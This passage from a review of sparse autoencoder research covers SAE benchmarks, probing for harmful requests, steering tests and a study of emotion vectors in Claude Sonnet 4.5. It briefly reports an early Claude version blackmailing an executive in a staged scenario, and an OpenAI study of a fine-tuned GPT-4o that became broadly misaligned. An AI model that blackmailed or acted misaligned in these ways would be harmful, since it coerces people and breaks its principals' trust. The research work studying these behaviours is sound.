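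The discussion also quotes a similar 2023 check by Bricken and colleagues, who found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", in a one-layer model with random weights. Other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the team could not interpret them. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

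Heap and colleagues found the same difference with a measure of their own. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token *i*. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

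Entropy isn't a good score on its own, because the model that received fresh noise for every token had the highest entropy and almost meaningless latents. But a latent with high entropy and an accurate label is better evidence of a meaningful feature. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs trained on real models may well learn meaningful features, and that the average label score doesn't show it.

### What the standard tests reward

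Chanin's audit covers six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. An SAE with a known dictionary provides a simple check on these tests, because its score should improve as it recovers the true features better.

One-latent and few-latent probing passed this check reasonably well. With a single latent, scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. But when the test could use 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though some matched the true directions much better than others.

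Probing is also noisy. Chanin ran the same test repeatedly on one SAE and calculated that one-latent scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The frozen decoder and the trained SAE differed by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but their scores still varied a good deal between seeds. The test may therefore have been too noisy to detect a real difference between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, can distinguish one-latent scores that differ by as little as 0.004, so it would be better for repeating the comparison.

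Two other tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, did much worse. Both ablate latents linked to one concept and check whether the effect is limited to that concept. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs for a random transformer have scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than SAEs for a trained one. At some settings, scores on both tests fell as training continued. Chanin advises against using either test. The tests' flaws weaken part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which had done well at removing single concepts, but don't affect their lower rate of absorption.

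Explained variance has a different weakness. It gives the most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that devoted 593 latents to the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although interfering with that direction after the first token hardly changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the output used two latents there.

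### Tests that separate trained from random

The clearest separation comes from models that play board games, where researchers know what the model should represent. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that predicts chess moves, then checked whether the latents identified board properties, such as which piece stood on a square. Shi and colleagues report the results.

| | Identifying board properties | Rebuilding the board |
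|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained transformer | 0.98 | 0.98 |

A chess position depends on all the moves so far, so a latent that tracks single tokens can't reveal it. The same study shows that counting pieces on their starting squares can inflate an SAE's score for rebuilding the board. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the SAE scored 0.52 with those squares included and 0.01 without them.

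Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, since useful chess concepts needn't be rare the way most words are. But some tests on language models also distinguish trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the ordinary GPT-2 and on a version with random weights. A large share of the trained model's latents recurred across seeds, but very few of the random model's did. The random model's latents could still get high label scores, so comparing seeds revealed a failure that the label scores did not.

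Fixed random directions also fail when a test requires precise control. Makelov and colleagues used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". They tested whether editing a few latents could have the same effect on the answer as replacing the activation with one from a different sentence. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with a frozen decoder did much worse on this test than trained ones.

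A labeled feature should also be absent from text that doesn't match its label. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAEs to check language models' predictions about clinical trials, tested SAE latents, neurons and random directions on passages written for a different feature. Neurons and random directions still counted as present in 36% to 66% of cases, because they are active on almost any text, compared with only 2% to 4% for SAE latents.

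Trained dictionaries can also contain useful information without being correct. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), when a slower dictionary-learning method started from a trained TopK dictionary, its correlation with the known answer rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. When it started from random directions, the correlation began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to get as high. The paper still judges the SAE's dictionary to be poor on its own.

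Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen baselines alongside any new kind of SAE and comparing the results on each measure separately, with several seeds where possible. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the check is practical for a small model. Because it compares whole dictionaries, it would not reveal a single faulty latent, such as the one that did not fire on "short".

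## Harmful intent: dictionary latents against direct linear probes

When researchers know which concept they want to detect, they can train a linear probe on labelled examples and check whether an SAE's latents do as well as the probe. Probes beat every latent in the first-letter test, but detecting a word's first letter has little practical use. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the same comparison for a more useful concept, whether a chatbot user is asking for help with something harmful.

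The researchers expected this task to favour SAEs. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data. A probe that uses only a few latents, each standing for a real concept, should be less likely to pick up such differences, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

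The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test for chatbots, with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing. A request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak worked. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

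The unfamiliar test set drew its prompts from other sources and used jailbreaks and harmless variations that did not appear in training, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set had 1,014 and the unfamiliar test set had 3,850.

The team used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

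No single latent could fit even the training set. About 20 together fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

A single latent is a linear probe with a cut-off, but its weights come from SAE training instead of labelled examples. On the labelled training set, it can at best match the best possible linear probe, so any advantage has to appear on new data.

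The SAE's training text was part of the problem, as it was for the Pile dictionary that lacked a clean "harmful request" latent. Google had trained its original SAEs for chat models on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no real replies from the model. Training the SAE further on the model's own conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training a new SAE only on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the harmful prompts to the SAE's training text.

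Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction. These probes could use every latent, so a lower score would mean that the reconstruction had lost relevant information or made it harder to use. The AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. Testing only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this drop.

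### What the team concluded

The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the training data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only Alpaca contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison. The linear probe might otherwise have learned these differences, so the SAE contributed to the probe's near-perfect score.

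The team offered several explanations for the SAE's poor result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or have learned them badly. It may also represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, in which case training a probe on few latents would not favor the real ones. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better training could fix a bad dictionary, but it would not help if harmful intent has no simple form in the model.

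The researchers lowered the priority of work on SAEs themselves and turned to other projects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately made deceptive. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them, but other groups had found similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and problems such as absorption and insensitive latents were accumulating. They kept SAEs as a tool but thought the field had somewhat over-invested in them.

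The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary one. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse score would have been fine, but that such a large gap suggested the SAE had not found the right concepts. Marks has the stronger argument on the narrow point, and the team wrote in its own report that it was confused about whether even an ideal SAE should outperform an ordinary probe.

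Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have learned the model's own concept of harm, which may differ from the one in the datasets. If so, predicting whether the model will refuse would be a fairer test. The refusal experiment on Qwen was similar to this test, and in it a single latent from the SAE trained on conversations did at least as well as the known refusal direction.

### 113 datasets

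A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each SAE probe on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

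They then tested whether adding SAE probes would improve results on new data for a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, this researcher would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would have been slightly worse than without them.

The team had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and reversed the labels of up to half the examples. SAE probes did not outperform ordinary probes on average under any of these conditions. Ordinary probes also did better on most of the eight datasets whose test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example by being in another language.

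One of those failures resembles Karne's results for Serbian. A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. When the team tried the phrase on its own, the latent did not activate on the French version.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues normally used only the last token. When they copied this approach on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probes learn which tokens to attend to, so much of the apparent advantage had come from reading the whole text.

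A more interesting success involved CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent's classifications often differed from the labels, and those sentences usually did look ungrammatical. 25% of the labels were wrong, according to a majority vote of three language models. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a linear probe trained on the faulty labels. Its overall accuracy was about the same, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The team later found that a linear probe could also expose the bad labels.

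SAE classifiers have since done better on another kind of unfamiliar text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared ways of detecting AI-written text with Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma model they fine-tuned for the task had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar text and 0.856 on the hardest unfamiliar set. A classifier using SAE latents from Gemma without fine-tuning scored 0.971 and 0.942. When they trained the SAEs further on texts from the task and used only latents whose labels scored above 0.7, the classifier scored 0.969 and 0.953.

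This shows that a classifier with readable parts can generalise well, but the SAE may not be the reason. When Dugan and colleagues took latents from the fine-tuned model instead, the classifier scored only 0.831 on the same unfamiliar set. The advantage may therefore come from ordinary Gemma's activations, which fine-tuning hadn't specialised. A linear probe on those activations would help settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

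### Detecting a concept and steering with it

A direction that detects a concept should ideally also be able to produce it in the model's output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both detection and production on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts per layer from the public labels of SAE latents and had GPT-4o-mini write texts containing each one. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included near misses, such as texts that used the same word in another sense.

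For steering, another model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Steered text that is full of the concept but doesn't address the question therefore scores zero.

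| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE latent that the label describes | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The concepts came from the latents' own labels, yet the latents detected them poorly. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference in means. Most of the detection failure therefore came from poor labelling, which Wu and colleagues partly blame on automatic labels that describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

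Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. The linear probe also had excellent detection but very weak steering. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept adds 1 to the first entry of an activation, and an unrelated property adds the same random amount to both entries. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the unrelated part, so a probe with weights (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between the mean activations with and without the concept is (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering.

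Prompting easily outperformed the other methods at steering, but these models are trained to follow instructions. Difference in means is a fairer comparison for an SAE, because both methods add a direction to the activations.

CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, reports a much larger gap between these two, but it compares them at different layers. The task is to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, and the score combines using the right language with staying relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 on the ordinary activations at layer 20 and 42.3 on the SAE's latents at layer 25. The two methods had different layers available, and the benchmark reports the selected setting for each. Layer 25 may just be a worse place to change the language. Showing that the SAE caused the gap would require running both methods at the same layer and choosing their settings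 in the same way.

### Choosing latents by their effect

Researchers usually pick a latent for steering by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this picks the wrong ones. They give each latent an input score, for how well it responds to its concept, and an output score, for how much turning it up promotes the tokens associated with its direction. One latent with a high input score was active on the word "primary", but turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". Steering with latents that had high output scores produced more fluent and relevant text. Computing the output score takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled data.

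Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better label scores also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six values of L0, and measured steering with the AxBench method. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between label score and steering was 0.298, which means that in roughly 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the better label score also steered better. The correlation was strongest at an L0 of about 50 and disappeared at the highest L0 values.

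They then increased each latent's activation and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Keeping only the latents that greatly raised or lowered this probability improved steering considerably.

| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
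| Chosen by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Among the latents chosen by change in confidence, the correlation between label scores and steering fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. A good label score therefore helps little in choosing an SAE for steering.

The improvement in the table somewhat overstates how well SAEs perform. Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents and kept the group that steered best. Selection also drops the concepts whose latents steer badly, so a researcher can learn from the higher average which latents work, but not whether any latent works for the concept they need.

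Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got better results by changing the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched each user-added tag, such as "baseball", to latents that were active on posts with that tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but stayed below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain probably came from better labels and from keeping the best matches. This supports the view that AxBench's results understated how well SAEs can steer. But the method uses labelled examples, which a researcher could use to compute a difference in means directly.

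Feature splitting may be another reason a single latent steers weakly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering, and suggests adding latents that point in a similar direction to a probe for the concept.

### Known and unknown concepts

In all these tests, the researcher names the concept first. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), some of whom also proposed the theory of atomic features, argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for acting on known concepts, as opposed to discovering unknown ones. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher can't say beforehand that it will answer the question, even if it is a familiar one, such as surprise.

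They accept the negative results and think there are good reasons for them. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so detection should suffer, and chat models already respond well to prompts. But an SAE can produce a list of concepts to consider, which a linear probe can't do.

Their main evidence comes from a method by Movva and colleagues for finding what in a set of texts predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. It trains an SAE on embeddings of the texts, picks the latents that best predict the outcome, and labels them. Each label then becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. Unlike many demonstrations of SAEs, this one compared the method with strong alternatives. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model for ideas, counting phrases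 or sorting the texts into topics, and human raters found its results more helpful.

Peng and colleagues also cite research on how language models plan. A model had written the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and was about to start the second. Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were already active, which suggested that the model had chosen the rhyme in advance. Experiments that intervened on the model confirmed this. Few people would have thought to train a probe for "rabbit" at that position.

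An unreliable latent does less damage when researchers use it only to suggest hypotheses. Once it has suggested a concept, they can mark which headlines contain that concept without using the latent again. A latent that misses a third of the surprising headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, and a wrong label leads to a hypothesis that fails its test. This convincingly addresses several faults in the earlier cases, including absorption and labels that fail in another script.

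If the dictionary has no latent for a concept, the concept never becomes a hypothesis, so later tests won't reveal the omission. The Sonnet dictionaries had few latents for biological weapons, so a search of them could have found many interesting concepts and still missed that one. An SAE is therefore well suited to finding concepts worth investigating, but a search that finds nothing harmful is weak evidence that a model is safe.

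SAEs also need to be compared with baselines when they are used for discovery. The DeepMind team noticed the question marks in their data by using an SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues first spotted a similar punctuation flaw in another dataset with one. But they could then reach the same conclusion with an ordinary probe, which scored highest on punctuation when they ran it over general text. In the discussion with Marks, one participant doubted that SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs. The headline study resolves that doubt for one kind of text data, but it doesn't show that an SAE is the best way to discover what a language model represents, since a concept can predict clicks whether or not any model uses it.

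Many safety problems also involve known concepts. A company that wants to detect harmful requests, for example, can name what it is looking for, so the probing results still apply. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who cares mostly about these problems may see little reason to do more research on SAEs.

Marks described a case that falls between the two categories, where researchers can name a concept but have no examples that isolate it. Suppose a model is trained only on questions where the right answer is also the one people expect. No labelled example can then show whether the model reports what it believes or what its listeners believe. He thinks much of the value of interpretability lies in such cases, because a person could read the latents and remove the unwanted ones. This worked well when he tested it by removing gender from a classifier of professions, but so did deleting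 the gendered words. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. For many concepts the data are now easy to obtain, since AxBench's probes needed only 144 examples each and a language model wrote half of them.

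## Claude Sonnet 4.5: finding emotion concepts by starting from stimuli

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, represents emotion concepts and whether these affect its behaviour. They do not claim that the model feels anything. To find the concepts, they used 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, all written by the model, which was far more examples per concept than AxBench had used.

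The team reversed the usual order of work with an SAE. They first chose the emotion concepts, then produced text to evoke them and looked for what changed inside the model.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and 100 situations, such as a flight delay that makes a traveller miss an important event. Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination, 205,200 in total. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the emotion.

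They then ran the stories through Claude and averaged the activation vectors within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over an emotion's 1,200 stories gives one vector *m* per emotion. The emotion vector is the difference between that average and the average for all the emotions:

v = m − (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₇₁)/171

Every emotion has the same 100 situations, so whatever is specific to flights or travellers mostly cancels out. Subtracting the overall average also removes anything that all the stories share. Suppose there were only three emotions, with averages of (5, 2) for joy, (5, 1) for surprise and (5, −3) for grief. The overall average is (5, 0), so the emotion vectors are (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, −3). If the first entry represented that the text was fiction, or that it was emotional at all, the method would miss it. The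 vectors also depend on the list of words, because each one describes how one emotion differs from the other 170.

The last step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Claude wrote a set of deliberately unemotional dialogues, and the team found the main directions along which activations varied in them, taking enough directions to cover half the variance. For each such direction *u*, of length one, they subtracted the part of the emotion vector that lay along it:

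v′ = v − (v · u)u

This made the vectors' activity less erratic from one token to the next, though the main findings held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Checks on other text

The team ran the vectors over a large collection of documents and chatbot conversations not used to make them. Each vector was most active on passages that illustrated the right emotion. But these passages, like an SAE latent's top-activating examples, can't show which emotional passages the vector misses.

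The researchers also wrote 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a message from a user whose dog died that morning. They measured activity just before Claude's reply, and the vector for the suggested emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector rose on all 12 prompts, probably because Claude was about to respond sympathetically. So the vectors at that position reflect the coming reply as well as the user's situation.

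A stricter test changed a number while keeping the wording almost the same. In one template, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rises to dangerous levels. In another version, a cheerful user says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. At the digit itself, early layers showed no systematic difference, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. A vector that tracked only emotional vocabulary would be unlikely to respond this way, because the words are cheerful in both messages.

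To find out whether the vectors influence Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and had Claude choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into scores with Elo, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. The activation of the "blissful" vector on a description correlated with the activity's score at 0.71, and that of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

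The team then steered with 35 of the vectors, adding each one to the activations on half of the activities and leaving the other half unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. The more positively a vector's activation correlated with Claude's preferences, the more steering with it tended to raise the scores (r = 0.85).

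That figure comes from fewer independent tests than it seems to. The emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so pleasantness alone could produce much of the correlation. The steering was also strong, using vectors half as long as an average activation vector. However, steering at most a fifth as strong had effects in a different experiment, where an early version of Claude blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs of a staged scenario. Steering with "desperate" raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

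The study doesn't criticise SAEs. The team says an early look at emotion-related latents helped set the project's direction, and cites another group that used SAEs to find emotion features arranged, like the emotion vectors, by pleasantness and intensity. The evidence for the vectors comes from the checks above rather than a comparison with SAE latents, so it gives no reason to think an SAE would have missed these concepts.

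### Cues and quirks in the stimuli

A story that never uses the word "desperate" can still contain words associated with desperation. In one of the published stories, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much such words could explain on their own by repeating the method without a language model. Each word had one fixed vector, learned from the words it tends to appear with, and a story's vector was the average of its words' vectors, so word order and context had no effect.

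Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories, covering 12 emotions, that another researcher had produced with a similar prompt and a much smaller model. The averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41% to 51% of the situations held out from the fitting, compared with 8% for guessing. Using only the fixed vector for the emotion word still gave 28% to 33%. The result was similar for comments written by people. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym hardly affected how well the word vectors separated 27 emotions.

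So sorting stories by emotion is poor evidence that Claude has anything beyond word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues would probably accept part of this, because they expected a simple embedding model to recover the same arrangement of emotions from the stories. But averaged word vectors can't explain the Tylenol result, where almost all the words stay the same, and they can't be steered. Barenholtz thinks the Tylenol and steering experiments are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

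Stories by one author may also share habits that have nothing to do with emotion. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the study on a Gemma base model with 205,200 new stories, all written by Claude, so its vectors come from running Gemma on Claude's fiction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) had two models each write a set of 1,539 stories, then ran both models on both sets. This useful control can show how much a vector depends on who wrote the text.

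One of Sofroniew and colleagues' own sets of stimuli proved misleading. They wanted a vector for what a character feels, even when the character is hiding it or talking about something else, so they generated five kinds of dialogue for this purpose and trained a linear probe to distinguish 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the kind, compared with 7% for guessing. But the probe was barely active on natural documents, and the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content. The team concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues, a problem the held-out scores alone had not revealed.

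Well-designed stimuli can also separate concepts that are correlated in ordinary text. Two speakers' emotions are often correlated in real conversations, and an SAE with too few latents tends to merge correlated features. The team had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a second, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. Both sets were much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking.

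### Contrasting texts inside a dictionary

Researchers can also use stimuli to search an existing SAE. For example, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt about Richard Feynman and looked up the most active latents. A single prompt also activates latents for grammar, punctuation and particular words, so it helps to compare its active latents with those for prompts that lack the concept.

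Suppose a researcher wants to find a latent for threats. They write four pairs of messages about a noise in the house at night. In each pair, the noise comes from an intruder in one message and a relative in the other. The researcher accidentally ends every message about an intruder with an exclamation mark. The table shows the activity of four latents on the eight messages.

| What the latent responds to | Intruder | Relative | Difference in means | Difference in share active |
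|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3, 2, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 75 points |
| The word "knife" | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 25 points |
| Being at home | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 points |
| Exclamation marks | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 100 points |

If the researcher looked only at the intruder messages, they would pick the "being at home" latent, which has the highest average activity. Matching the pairs removes that latent. Ranking by difference in means then puts the "knife" latent first, because of one message, while ranking by difference in share active puts the exclamation mark latent first. More pairs would fix the first problem, since most of the new intruders wouldn't have a knife, but they wouldn't fix the second unless the researcher also changed the punctuation.

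The table also shows that the threat latent is inactive on the third intruder message, perhaps because a narrower latent for burglary has absorbed that case. The researcher would miss this gap in a corpus search, but can see it here because they know the message contains a threat, just as Karne knew that the Serbian sentences had the same meaning as the English ones.

In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba used the difference in share active to find latents for toxic language in two Qwen3 models. For each of 13 languages, they took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and ranked every latent by

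(share of toxic texts where it is active) − (share of clean texts where it is active)

They kept at most ten latents from a layer and called a new text toxic if any of them was active on any token. In English, the best layer of each model had an F1 score above 0.90 on 1,000 held-out texts. These scores are slightly inflated because they used the same texts to choose the best layer. Latents found with English text also worked for many other languages, especially in the larger model. The method doesn't use labels for the latents, so it avoids the problem that made AxBench's label-chosen latents poor detectors.

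Researchers can also keep the texts fixed and compare two versions of a model. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice in a narrow subject. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and ranked an SAE's latents by how much more active they were in the fine-tuned model. They then steered with the top-ranked latents to see which ones affected the behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect, which they called "toxic persona", was active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. This method didn't require guessing beforehand that such a latent would matter, but it did require noticing the misalignment and choosing prompts that brought it out.

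### Sixty-five thousand tests

A search for a single emotion vector produces one candidate, while a search through a dictionary compares every latent, and some will differ between the two sets of texts by chance. The larger Qwen3 model's dictionaries have about 65,000 latents. Even if none of them had anything to do with toxicity, more than 3,000 could pass a significance test at the 5% level.

The usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the accepted latents that are there by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the latents by *p*-value, the probability that a useless latent would show a difference at least as large. If there are *m* latents and the researcher will tolerate a false discovery rate of *q*, the procedure finds the largest *k* for which

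k-th smallest p-value ≤ (k/m) × q

and keeps the first *k* latents. For a single latent to pass on its own at a rate of 10%, its *p*-value has to be below about 0.0000015. Four texts in each set are hopeless. Even if a latent is active on all four intruder messages and none of the others, a test based on ranks gives a *p*-value of 0.03. It takes at least 12 texts in each set before a perfect latent can pass.

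With thousands of texts, chance differences are hardly a problem. For Qwen's toxicity search, the largest gap that chance would typically produce among 65,000 latents is only about 7 percentage points, and a useful toxicity latent should show a much larger gap. But more text doesn't help the procedure reject the exclamation-mark latent, because its difference is real. More text also makes trivial differences statistically significant, so a researcher needs to set a minimum effect size.

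Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a different procedure on Pythia-70M. For each latent, it creates an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the answer. A classifier then learns from the latents and the copies together. Each latent's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight:

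W = |weight of latent| − |weight of copy|

A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of latents scoring below −*t* is an estimate of how many useless ones score above *t*. The researcher can then set *t* to keep the estimated false discovery rate at the chosen level. In a test on positive and negative film reviews with a target rate of 10%, 129 of 512 latents passed.

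Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also fail because its signal is weak or because another latent carries the same information. The guarantee also depends on how well the copies imitate the latents. Enkhbayar built the copies from a bell-curve approximation, which suits latents poorly because they are exactly zero on many inputs. The procedure needs more texts than latents, so the test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 latents. This leaves out the rare latents, including most of those that someone searching for a topic like biological weapons would want to find.

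### What a latent tracks and what it does

Even a difference that isn't due to chance or a confound doesn't show the effect of steering with a latent or ablating it. Suppose two latents have the same value in every text collected, but the model's answer depends only on the second. Both have the same correlation with the answer, the same difference in means and the same *p*-value. Steering with the first latent doesn't change the answer, but no statistic calculated from the recorded activations and answers can distinguish it from the second.

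*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. Natural prompts show only how a model responds to the combinations of activity that those prompts produce. Steering usually pushes the activation in a direction that those combinations don't cover. When it does, the recorded data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

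Anyone with access to the model's weights can get the missing information from a gradient, a list of how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation vector changes. Computing it takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. The predicted effect of an edit is

predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

For example, if a latent has a value of 3 and the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of activity along the latent's direction, ablating the latent should lower the output by about 0.6.

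Guo and colleagues tested this on SAEs for GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital or doing simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by statistical importance barely changed this probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

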